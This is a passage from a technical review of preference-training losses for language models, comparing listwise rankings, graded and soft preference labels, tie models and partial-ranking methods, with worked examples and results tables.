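Plackett-Luce was slightly ahead of DPO every time, but for the 1.5-billion-parameter model the difference was only about one standard error. A higher correlation doesn't guarantee better writing. On the 7-billion-parameter model, f-RPO had the highest correlation but was slightly worse than Plackett-Luce at identifying the best of the five responses.

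Longer rankings improved results in this study, contrary to what Tang and Feng found. The difference probably comes from the data. Haldar and colleagues kept only rankings in which every response scored clearly above the next, which removed close and doubtful orders. The five responses in each ranking also came from models or settings chosen to differ in strength. Before filtering, the weakest model wrote the bottom response in about 80% of lists. Lower ranks are more useful when the gaps are this wide, but much of what a model learns from them could be how to recognise a weak model's writing.

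### Why all pairs helped in one study and hurt in another

Training on all pairs raised the average win rate of Zhao and colleagues' larger model by 11 points compared with training on only the best-worst pair. In Tang and Feng's experiment, it lowered the length-controlled win rate by 8 points, most likely because of how they fed the pairs to the model.

A ranking of the top two out of five responses implies seven pairs, four won by the best response and three by the second-best. Tang and Feng say that splitting rankings this way greatly enlarged the dataset, and training took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5. This is about what we would expect if each pair became a separate training example, because the model would go through roughly seven times as many examples. It would also see the best response to each prompt at least four times. The InstructGPT team saw overfitting with shuffled pairs like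 these. Their remedy, which Zhao and colleagues also used, was to average the loss within each prompt.

Haldar and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation. Each DPO batch had 160 pairs, and each Plackett-Luce batch had 16 rankings of five, which also contain 160 pairs. With the number of updates equal, DPO on pairs improved on the starting model and did only slightly worse than Plackett-Luce.

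If the all-pairs model did worse, the cause was probably overfitting. The selection of pairs is unlikely to be the cause, because the pairs from a top-two ranking avoid the bias of the best-worst pair.

The studies also took their responses from different sources. Tang and Feng's came from the model being trained, which had already been through preference training, so many were probably close in quality. Zhao and colleagues' came from several models. Their best-worst pairs may often have matched a strong model's answer with a weak one's, so the model being trained may have learned to recognise which model wrote an answer, as He and colleagues' results also suggested. This could explain why the best-worst pair did so badly on Mistral-7B. Settling the question would require training on the same rankings twice, once with the pairs averaged and once with them separate.

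### Equal rankings but unequal training

Training on five responses per prompt takes more computation than training on two. In Tang and Feng's experiment, the list methods trained for 3.5 hours and DPO for 1.5. The learning curves show that Mallows-RMJ with the top two roughly matched DPO's final performance after about 40% of the data, or about 1.4 hours, so the two methods performed about equally well for the same training time. DPO might have stopped improving with more time, but Tang and Feng don't report training it for a second pass or on additional prompts.

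Whether this is unfair to DPO depends on whether labeling or training is the main expense. Both methods need the same labels, because finding the best and worst of five responses requires judging all five. Two more hours of training add little to the expense of paying people to read five long answers. If a reward model supplies the labels, labeling more prompts adds little expense, and training DPO on best-worst pairs from twice as many prompts is a realistic alternative that none of these studies tested.

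### Rankings made by people

Only one of the language model experiments described here trained on whole rankings that people had made. Liu and colleagues took English prompts with exactly three ranked responses from OpenAssistant, a public dataset that volunteers wrote and ranked. They had about 2,600 prompts for training and 155 for validation. They used the T5-large model again and had PaLM 2 compare its answers with the response people had ranked first.

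| Loss | Win rate | Wins out of 155 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 25.5% | 39.5 |
| Plackett-Luce | 23.5% | 36.5 |
| LambdaLoss | 27.1% | 42 |

The half wins presumably come from ties. LambdaLoss beat the all-pairs method by 2.5 prompts and beat Plackett-Luce by 5.5. With 155 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points for each win rate and about 4.9 points for the difference between two independent win rates. The largest difference in the table is 3.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

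All three models answered the same prompts, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But a difference of five and a half wins would be statistically significant only if LambdaLoss and Plackett-Luce had different outcomes on no more than about seven of the 155 prompts, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size would require about 2,300 prompts, or fewer if the models' results were strongly correlated.

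The experiment also could not test the main advantage of LambdaLoss, its use of score gaps. OpenAssistant gave only ranks, so Liu and colleagues converted every ranking into the same three scores, about 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, which made a near-tie look identical to a clear win. The study had no best-worst condition for these prompts either.

*Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* combines users' feedback on pictures into ranked lists and trains image generators on them with a Plackett-Luce version of DPO. It reports better image quality and closer agreement with preferences than pairwise DPO. This is some evidence for training on whole lists, but people can compare several pictures at a glance, so their rankings of pictures may be more reliable than their rankings of long answers.

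A developer who already has human rankings can run the missing test without collecting new training labels. The test should compare training on the best-worst pair, on all pairs averaged within each prompt, and with Plackett-Luce on the top two and on the full order. Each method should get the same number of updates, and a second version of the best-worst run should match the training time of the list methods. Several runs of each would show how much the results vary by chance. The final comparison should correct for response length and use human judges on at least some of the prompts, because a language model judge may favor the same responses as the reward models behind most of the published results.

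## Keeping how much better one response is

A ranking doesn't record how much better one response is than another. Raters can add this information by giving a grade such as "much better", a score or an amount of money, and developers have tried several losses that use it. Most studies report better models, but the gains are less consistent when the labels came from people rather than from a reward model or a language model judge. Graded labels are also ambiguous, because a rater may choose "slightly better" either when the difference is small or when they are unsure of it.

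### Why order alone cannot settle a trade-off

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two models that differ on three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 units each. Counting wins favours B by two to one, although A is far more useful.

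No training method that learns only which response is better can always find the best available model. The proof uses two prompts and two models, each of which gives the better response to one prompt. Suppose two developers agree about which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their raters would record identical comparisons, so the method would choose the same model for both, and one developer would get the wrong model.

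The problem persists because training usually doesn't improve every answer. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run, the loss on 27% of them rose above its starting value.

The Bradley-Terry model infers how much better one response is from how often people prefer it, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that frequency is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious mistake and accurate health advice to dangerous advice, so the model treats the two gaps as equally large. Most datasets also have only one judgment per pair, so the frequency can't be measured directly.

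A developer who knows that medical prompts matter more could give them more weight in training without asking raters anything new. That would help with the example above, but it wouldn't distinguish a dangerous error from a clumsy sentence when both occur in medical answers.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum used willingness to pay, a method from economics. Raters saw two responses, chose the better one and entered the most they would hypothetically pay to get it instead of the other. In a variant, raters valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Five raters supplied more than 25,000 judgments on prompts from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset, and they reported that naming an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time per comparison.

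The amounts look sensible at the extremes. In one example with a high value (6.34), the rejected response was a spreadsheet error message. In one with a low value (0.13), both responses explained "nuclear family" accurately, and one was more formal.

To train on an amount w for moving from response y to response y′, Whitfill and Slocum replace the DPO loss with a squared error:

$$\big(\beta\,[\,h(y')-h(y)\,]-w\big)^2.$$

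In cardinal DPO (CDPO), the push on a pair at the start of training is proportional to w, the value of the improvement, so an improvement worth $5 gets five times the push of one worth $1. Ordinary DPO pushes both pairs equally. CDPO also stops separating the two responses once the gap between them reaches w, whereas widening the gap always lowers DPO's loss a little.

Three experiments compared the methods. In the first, two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could also say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%.

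The second experiment used a reward model's estimates of how much better one response was than another to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. But the same reward model was also used to measure these results.

The third used the human amounts, and the results were weaker. The trained models' implied rewards matched the raters' choices on held-out pairs 51.6% of the time for CDPO and 51.1% for DPO, hardly better than guessing. Weighting each pair by its amount raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. CDPO did better than DPO on differences of substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%), which is the intended trade-off. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 5.9% against DPO's 3.8%, a difference of about ten wins on 500 problems.

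The results also depended heavily on β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO matched 65% of the raters' choices and DPO matched 50%. With β at 0.25, both matched only 34%. Whitfill and Slocum did not train CDPO with every amount set to the same value, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the amounts and how much from the squared error.

Regression can also train a reward model on scores for single responses, by minimising $(r(x,y)-\text{score})^2$. This keeps how good each response is, as well as the gaps between responses. However, Bansal and colleagues saw a benefit only when the final evaluators also gave scores.

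### Margins and weights

A simpler approach keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and requires a wider gap for stronger preferences. Meta used it for the reward models in *Llama 2* (2023). Raters chose between two responses and labelled their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". The loss was

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big),$$

where the margin m depends on the label. If the reward difference is 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3. The larger loss comes with a stronger push to separate the responses, 0.88 instead of 0.27.

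The margin changes what a reward difference means. Suppose raters choose the same response nine times out of ten and always call it "significantly better". Without a margin, the best-fitting difference is log 9, or about 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% preference. A margin of 3 raises it to about 5.1, which without the margin would correspond to a preference of more than 99%.

Meta found that the margin could make the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on the pairs that were already easiest to tell apart. The final helpfulness model agreed with raters on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in its test set, 67.5% of the "better" pairs, 60.9% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the "negligibly better/unsure" pairs.

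*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had diminished as the dataset grew. Raters still labelled the preferred response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better", but Meta used only pairs with the top two labels for reward modelling and DPO. Meta therefore used the labels to choose which pairs to keep, but they had no further effect on the loss.

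Other developers have taken margins from model scores. *UltraFeedback* (2023) sets the margin for its reward model to the difference between the two responses' scores. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared several losses that widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses and found that the plain Bradley-Terry loss gave the best balance across categories. That result is weak evidence about graded labels, because the Skywork preference data records only which response is better.

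Another option, which NVIDIA proposed for its HelpSteer2 dataset, is to multiply each pair's loss by the strength of the preference. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the strongest preferences have three times the influence of the weakest. If all the judgments of a pair have the same grade, weighting doesn't change the best-fitting difference, which is still log 9 in the example above. The weights matter when the model can't fit every pair and fits some more closely than others.

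The evidence doesn't clearly favour weights or margins. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's researchers got better results from weights than from Llama 2's margins. In the paper's own experiments with DPO, margins did better, with a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 12.4% against 11.0% for weights. Both methods used score gaps from language model judges.

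### Soft target probabilities

The ordinary loss treats every label as certain, so it always rewards a wider gap. A soft label replaces that certainty with a target probability p:

$$-p\,\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

This loss is smallest when Δ equals log(p/(1 − p)), so the target sets a finite reward gap. Apple has trained with soft labels of this kind. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example targets for four grades. It also gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 as margins that Meta tried for Llama 2. The table compares the push on a pair whose reward difference is already 1.

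| Label | Margin | Push with the margin | Soft target | Gap at which the soft push stops | Push with the soft target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.22 |
| Better | 2 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.6 | −0.08 |

For the weakest label, the gap between the two rewards is already too wide, so the soft target narrows it. The margin loss would keep widening it.

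*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO; Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) calculates the target from the score gap as σ(γ × gap) and chooses γ by its accuracy on validation data. If γ were 0.5, a gap of one point would give a target of 0.62 and a gap of three points 0.82. The paper compares MMPO with DPO on GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback and on the net votes that Reddit users gave to replies. The results are scores out of 10 on MT-Bench.

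| Model and labels | Before | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, GPT-4 scores | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B, Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, GPT-4 scores | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B, Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

MMPO helped more with the votes, which are noisier. On those labels, DPO made the larger model worse than it had been before training.

MMPO's gains in GPT-4's scores are too small to be convincing. When Kim and colleagues removed the tied pairs, only 6% of the data, DPO's score for the larger model fell from 7.40 to 6.93. Removing so few pairs probably shouldn't lower the score by almost half a point, so scores may vary between runs by more than the 0.13 that separates MMPO from DPO. The test of label smoothing, which gives every pair the same soft target, is more informative. Label smoothing scored 7.12 at both settings tested, so there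 is no sign that softer targets help unless they vary with the gap between the two responses.

Soft targets may also limit overfitting. In the third pass through the data, the DPO model's reward gaps rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while the MMPO model's gaps stayed moderate and its score rose.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) justify soft labels statistically in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They assume that the expected label for response A equals the share of people who prefer it. If 80% of people prefer A, yes-or-no labels would be 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.40. With a middle option worth 0.5, raters could give 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%. The average would still be 0.8, but the standard deviation would fall to 0.24. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise.

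They tested this by using a large reward model to simulate labels, then training two smaller reward models on them, with five runs for each type of label. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons for testing reward models.

| Labels | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

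Most of the improvement came from adding one middle level. But the simulation was designed so that its labels were right on average, and human raters' labels may not be. Someone who says "slightly better" doesn't necessarily mean that 75% of people would agree.

### Learning where each grade begins

Margins, weights and soft targets all require the developer to assign numbers to the grades. Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the numbers instead, with a standard statistical method called ordinal regression. The rater's impression of the difference is the reward difference Δ plus random noise, and thresholds divide the possible impressions into grades. For a scale from −3 to 3 with thresholds $t_1<t_2<t_3$,

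$$P(\text{grade at least }k)=\sigma(\Delta-t_k),\qquad k=1,2,3.$$

Subtracting neighbouring probabilities gives the chance of each exact grade. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for negative grades are −t₁, −t₂ and −t₃. If the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and the reward difference is 1, the model predicts these grades:

| Grade | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
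| Probability | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to make the observed grades likely. If the model already puts every training pair in the right interval, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds by the same factor always lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore penalize large thresholds.

They tested the method on human labels from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's two graded datasets. The two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks gave twelve comparisons. The table shows each method's average accuracy over the six results on each benchmark.

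| Method | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Best in how many of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Weight | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |
| Thresholds, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 |
| Thresholds, asymmetric | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| Thresholds, penalty for each one on the wrong side | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |

The symmetric version did best overall, by 1.0 point on RM-Bench and 1.7 on RewardBench. Individual results varied much more. On RewardBench, it beat weights by 8.6 points for Llama trained on HelpSteer2 and lost to them by 2.1 points for Mistral. All the runs used the same random seed, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

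These comparisons omit the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores grades. Afsharrad and colleagues did include it in a separate test of Llama trained on HelpSteer2, where it made 433 errors on RewardBench and the symmetric version made 282. This is the best evidence here that human grades improve a reward model, although it covers only one model and one dataset. They also report that the average error was 87% smaller in reward units, but that figure is hard to interpret because the penalty on thresholds keeps all of the new model's rewards small.

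The new model could also predict grades. On 448 test pairs, it gave the exact grade 29.7% of the time and was within one grade 72.5% of the time. The margin-trained model, with thresholds added afterwards, managed 16.1% and 48.7%. Those thresholds were set using the data the reward model had trained on, where its gaps were probably too wide, so held-out data might have given a better result.

### When raters use the scale differently

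A common objection to graded labels is that one rater may call a response "much better" when another would call it "slightly better". Comparing two responses removes part of this inconsistency, because a rater who scores everything a point too high still gives the same differences as other raters. But a rater who rarely uses the ends of the scale gives smaller differences than one who uses them often.

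Learned thresholds adjust for uneven spacing between grades, such as a larger step from "better" to "much better" than from "slightly better" to "better". Afsharrad and colleagues use one set of thresholds for everybody, so their method doesn't adjust for individual habits. A developer who records which rater gave each label could estimate separate thresholds for each person. Afsharrad and colleagues also found that moving labels by one grade made little difference. RewardBench averages were between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when every label had moved, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. The method evidently tolerates small disagreements about the scale, but the result also suggests that the exact grade contributes little to accuracy on that benchmark.

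Whitfill and Slocum adjust for individual habits by dividing each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. If one person's amounts are always ten times another's, their adjusted amounts are identical. The adjustment assumes that everyone judged a similar mix of pairs. A rater who was given the most serious errors would have a large standard deviation because of those errors, and dividing by it would make them look ordinary.

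Chittepu and colleagues avoid the scale altogether by asking which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator sees one pair in which A beat B and another, possibly for a different prompt, in which C beat D, and says which win was clearer. The training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{strong}}-\Delta_{\text{weak}}\big),$$

where each Δ is the model's current gap for that pair. The gap for the weaker preference serves as the margin for the stronger one. Training treats this margin as fixed, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. It also limits the margin to between 0 and 10 and calculates it from a slowly updated copy of the model, to keep training stable.

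In their main experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback. They used the gaps between the dataset's scores to decide which preference in each comparison was stronger, then discarded the scores. They ran the training six times with each method. The next table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate against ordinary DPO, as judged by a reward model.

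| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.7% | – |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 11.7% | 54.9% |
| Margin equal to the score gap | 12.4% | 61.3% |
| Weight equal to the score gap | 11.0% | 53.7% |
| Which preference is stronger, random comparisons | 14.2% | 62.4% |
| Which preference is stronger, each preference equally often | 12.3% | 57.8% |

Random comparisons of preference strength worked better than margins based on exact scores, even though they contained less information. A strong preference is more likely to be the stronger of the two compared, so the model trains on strong preferences more often. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, the model classified 80% of test pairs correctly, compared with 71% for random comparisons, but wrote worse answers. Chittepu and colleagues think the model fitted weak and noisy preferences at the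 expense of strong ones.

In a smaller test, GPT-4.1-mini compared preferences from a sample of 5,000. The method's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 12.4%, compared with 11.8% for score margins and 8.9% for DPO. Neither experiment used human raters, so it is unclear whether people find these questions easier than grading. They require more reading. At the reading speed given earlier, 10,000 comparisons with four 500-token responses each would take about 1,300 hours. Asking raters to compare pairs they have just judged would take less time.

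This format doesn't fully solve the trade-off problem either. In the example of the medical error and the two style improvements, raters would say the medical preference was stronger than each style preference, but not whether it outweighed both together. This is why Whitfill and Slocum ask for amounts that can be added.

### Strength, confidence and agreement

Strength is how much an improvement matters, confidence is how sure a rater is about the choice, and agreement is the share of raters who would choose the same response. The three often rise together. Meta found that raters agreed more when the two responses in a pair were more distinct. But one can be high while another is low, as in these invented cases.

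| Difference between the responses | Strength | Confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One has an obvious spelling mistake | Low | High | High |
| They give different drug doses that the rater can't check | High | Low | Low |
| One is formal and the other chatty | High for some raters | High | Low |
| One contains a dangerous error that everyone notices | High | High | High |

A rater could reasonably label both the spelling mistake and the drug doses "slightly better", the first because the difference is small and the second because the rater is unsure which response is better. Averaging can give the difference in tone the same label. If two raters give the formal answer a 3 and a third gives it a −3, the average is 1, although none of them thought the difference was slight.

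Existing labels often mix how much better a response is with how sure the rater is or how many people would agree. Llama 2's lowest label, "negligibly better/unsure", covers both a small difference and an uncertain rater. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response, which asks raters to predict agreement instead of judging how much better the response is. The Reddit votes that Kim and colleagues used reflect how many people liked a reply, not how much better any one of them thought it was.

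The right loss depends on which meaning a label has. A soft target suits confidence and agreement, because both are about the chance that someone would choose the other response. It is wrong for the spelling mistake, where a target of 0.75 would tell the model that a quarter of people prefer the misspelled version. A low weight would be better, since it keeps the direction certain but lets more important pairs take priority. With separate labels for strength s and probability p, a DPO loss can use both:

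$$-s\,\big[\,p\log\sigma(\Delta)+(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big],\qquad \Delta=\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,].$$

For the drug doses, s would be high and p close to one half until someone with medical knowledge had checked them.

A weight is less suitable for a reward model that will guide reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so the size of a reward gap determines how much an improvement on one prompt counts against a loss on another. The weight affects how closely the reward model fits a pair but doesn't make the size of the gap represent importance. Regression on the amounts makes the gap represent importance, provided the amounts are reliable.

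Raters need separate questions about which response is better, how much the difference matters and how sure they are, but they can answer all three after a single reading. Measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same pair. A developer with an existing dataset can ask the original raters to revisit a few hundred "slightly better" labels and say whether they meant that the difference was small or that they were unsure which response was better.

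## Handling ties, incomplete rankings and doubtful orders

Raters may find two responses equally good, leave them uncompared, or pick one without much confidence. Each case calls for a different loss, but datasets often record all three as ordinary wins or omit them. The Plackett-Luce model can handle uncompared responses exactly, and for short lists the calculation takes almost no compute. Ties need a separate model because uncompared responses, unlike tied ones, may differ greatly in quality.

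### Forcing or dropping a tie

*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a common set of DPO pairs built from UltraFeedback. Two answers to a question about Ninette de Valois both mention ballet and the founding of the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave each a score of 8.5, but the dataset lists one of them as chosen. The most visible difference is that the chosen answer ends by stating 95% confidence, so training on the pair encourages the model to add such statements even though GPT-4 did not score that answer higher.

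If a tie is recorded as a win for one response, DPO's first step pushes the two responses apart exactly as it would after a clear win. If a developer breaks ties at random, these pushes roughly cancel over many prompts and mainly add noise. If every tie goes to the longer response, they add up to a preference for length that no rater expressed.

Dropping ties loses information instead. Suppose people compare A and B 100 times, preferring A 30 times and B 10 times and calling the other 60 ties. The 40 wins alone suggest that A has three times the weight of B. In a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a rater names a winner only if the noisy difference between the responses exceeds a threshold α:

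$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma(\Delta-\alpha),\qquad P(B\text{ wins})=\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha),\qquad \Delta=u_A-u_B.$$

Ties take up the remaining probability. This is the learned-threshold model of the previous section with a single threshold. The model gives A only about twice the weight of B when fitted to all 100 answers.

The result depends on the model. Davidson's 1970 model makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two weights, and would leave the ratio at three. But in both models a tie is most likely between equal responses. If a pair's only judgment is a tie, dropping it discards everything the rater said about that pair.

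### Tie models for pairs

TODO, Guo and colleagues' method, puts DPO's reward difference into the Rao-Kupper model with α fixed at 0.5. Two responses with equal rewards then have a 24% chance of a tie, and two whose rewards differ by 3 have a 5% chance. Training on a tied pair pulls the two rewards together, and has no effect if they are already equal. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds versions of DPO from both the Rao-Kupper and the Davidson model.

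Guo and colleagues trained two models on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, replacing up to 30% of the clear preferences with ties. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10.

| Share of ties | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, TODO | Llama 3-8B, DPO | Llama 3-8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

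TODO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but for Mistral its lead was largest when the data contained no ties. Without ties, TODO is DPO with a margin of 0.5 on every pair, so much of the improvement probably comes from the margin.

A test on human votes from Chatbot Arena is more favourable to modelling ties. When ties made up 17% of the training data, TODO's accuracy on test pairs rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. If this test set has 1,500 pairs, as the UltraFeedback one does, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Both methods' MT-Bench scores rose with ties in the data, from 5.52 to 5.83 for TODO and from 5.50 to 5.71 for DPO.

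### Adding up the compatible rankings

Now suppose a rater puts A and B above C and D and gives no further order. Four full rankings are compatible with this answer. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the Plackett-Luce model gives them these chances:

| Ranking | Chance |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.20 |
| A, B, D, C | 0.10 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.13 |
| B, A, D, C | 0.06 |

Only one of these orders can be the rater's full order, so the chance of the answer is the sum of their chances, 0.50. The loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. The 0.325 chance given earlier for naming A best and D worst is also a sum, over the two possible orders of B and C.

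The first training step raises A and B by 0.58 each and lowers C and D by 0.58 each. Recording the answer as A, B, C, D would make the changes uneven again, as with a full ranking, and all the differences within the two groups would come from the invented order.

The sum allows any order within a group, but it doesn't make the members equal. Training may end with A far above B, which is acceptable if the rater never compared them but wrong if the rater called them a tie. Turner and colleagues fit a model that treats a tie as a separate outcome. At each choice, the rater may pick one response or a tied group, and the group's probability depends on the geometric mean of its members' weights and on how common ties of that size are. They expect their software to work well with ties of up to four items. The list methods described next all treat tied responses as unordered rather than equal.

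### Comparisons have to be taken together

A rater who names A as the best of three responses has made two comparisons, A over B and A over C. If the weights are equal, A has a 1/2 chance of winning each comparison, and multiplying the two chances gives 1/4. The correct chance is 1/3, since each of the three responses is equally likely to come first. The comparisons are not independent because they share A. If A beat B, it probably did well on this occasion, so its chance of beating C rises to 2/3.

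*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why its method, POLPO, handles all the comparisons in a list jointly. Treating them as separate pairs pushes A up by 1 in the first step, while the joint loss pushes it up by 0.67. Using separate pairs can also give inconsistent estimates when a ranking is incomplete, as an earlier section showed.

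POLPO gets its comparisons from automatic checks, such as tests of a program. One program ranks above another only if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more (*Pareto dominance*). Suppose program 1 passes the first two of three tests, program 2 passes only the third, and program 3 passes only the first. Program 1 ranks above program 3, but program 2 can't be ranked against either. Three full rankings fit this partial order, and their probabilities sum to $w_1/(w_1+w_3)$. This sum doesn't depend on program 2, so the loss is the ordinary DPO loss for programs 1 and 3.

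### What the sum costs

Adding up rankings one by one is impractical for large groups, since a top group of twenty has more than 10¹⁸ possible orders. The bottom group adds nothing to the cost, because the chances of all its orders sum to one. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, used the Gumbel-noise form of the model to replace the sum with an integral. If G is the top group and W is the total weight of everything below it,

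$$P(G\text{ first})=\int_0^1\prod_{i\in G}\left(1-u^{\,w_i/W}\right)du.$$

For A and B above C and D, W is 3 and the integral is 1 − 3/11 − 3/7 + 3/15, or 0.50 again. With several groups, we apply the formula to each in turn and multiply the results. Computing time grows roughly with the cube of the group's size.

POLPO also handles comparisons that don't divide the list into neat groups. For each set of responses still to be ranked, it computes the probability of completing the ranking without contradicting a recorded comparison. Ten responses have at most 1,024 such sets, far fewer than the number of possible rankings. Yamashita and colleagues found that the extra computation took at most 0.12% of the time of a training update with eight or sixteen responses per prompt.

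Two other methods from 2026 use approximations. Mult-DPO, from Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, is a method for recommendation, where a user may like dozens of items. It imagines drawing k items from the full list, with replacement, and asks how likely it is that the draws produce each of the k liked items exactly once:

$$k!\prod_{i\in G}\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

This never exceeds the exact chance, so its negative logarithm is an upper bound on the exact loss. The gap between the two losses is at most $(k-1)\log(1+w_G/W)$, where $w_G$ is the total weight of the liked items. It shrinks as the other items become stronger or more numerous. Ma and colleagues had already used the same bound as a baseline, crediting it to a 2010 paper by Hino and colleagues.

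GraphDPO (Liu, Sun and colleagues, *Beyond Pairs*, 2026) compares each response with all the responses known to be worse and averages the resulting losses. Two responses with no recorded order appear in the same comparison only if both are worse than a third response. When the responses are in ordered groups, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of responses.

The next table shows the result of applying each method to "A and B above C and D". The pushes are calculated at weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and GraphDPO's are given before averaging.

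| Method | Chance, equal weights | Chance, weights 8, 4, 2, 1 | Push on A | Push on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | 0.17 | 0.50 | +0.18 | +0.38 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07 | +0.47 |
| GraphDPO | 0.11 | 0.42 | +0.27 | +0.43 |
| Four separate pairs | 0.06 | 0.38 | +0.31 | +0.53 |

Mult-DPO lowers A even though the rater put it in the top group. Its formula is largest when the liked items have equal weights, so training moves those weights closer together. This may suit real ties, but a rater who left two responses uncompared did not say they were equal. For lists of four to ten responses, the exact loss takes little enough computation that neither approximation is necessary, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as infeasible even for groups of moderate size.

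### What the experiments found

Zhu and colleagues tested Mult-DPO on book, film and conversational recommendations. The film data, MovieLens, contains people's star ratings, but the disliked items were picked at random from films the user had not rated. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Mult-DPO scored 0.075 on NDCG for the top five films, against 0.067 for DPO on all pairs. The gain was larger for conversational recommendations from Reddit users (0.137 against 0.115) and within the margin of error for books.

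Using four levels of liking instead of two raised a smaller model's film recommendation score from 0.065 to 0.073. The finer human grades therefore contained useful information, but choosing film titles is much simpler than writing long answers. Zhu and colleagues did not report whether training with the exact loss would have produced better recommendations.

Liu and colleagues tested GraphDPO on mathematics and programming, with eight answers per prompt, labelled by automatic checks. The figures below are the percentage of correct answers on the two mathematics benchmarks and the pass rate on hidden tests for APPS, a set of programming problems.

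| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best-worst pair | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| Plackett-Luce, strict order | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LambdaLoss type | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

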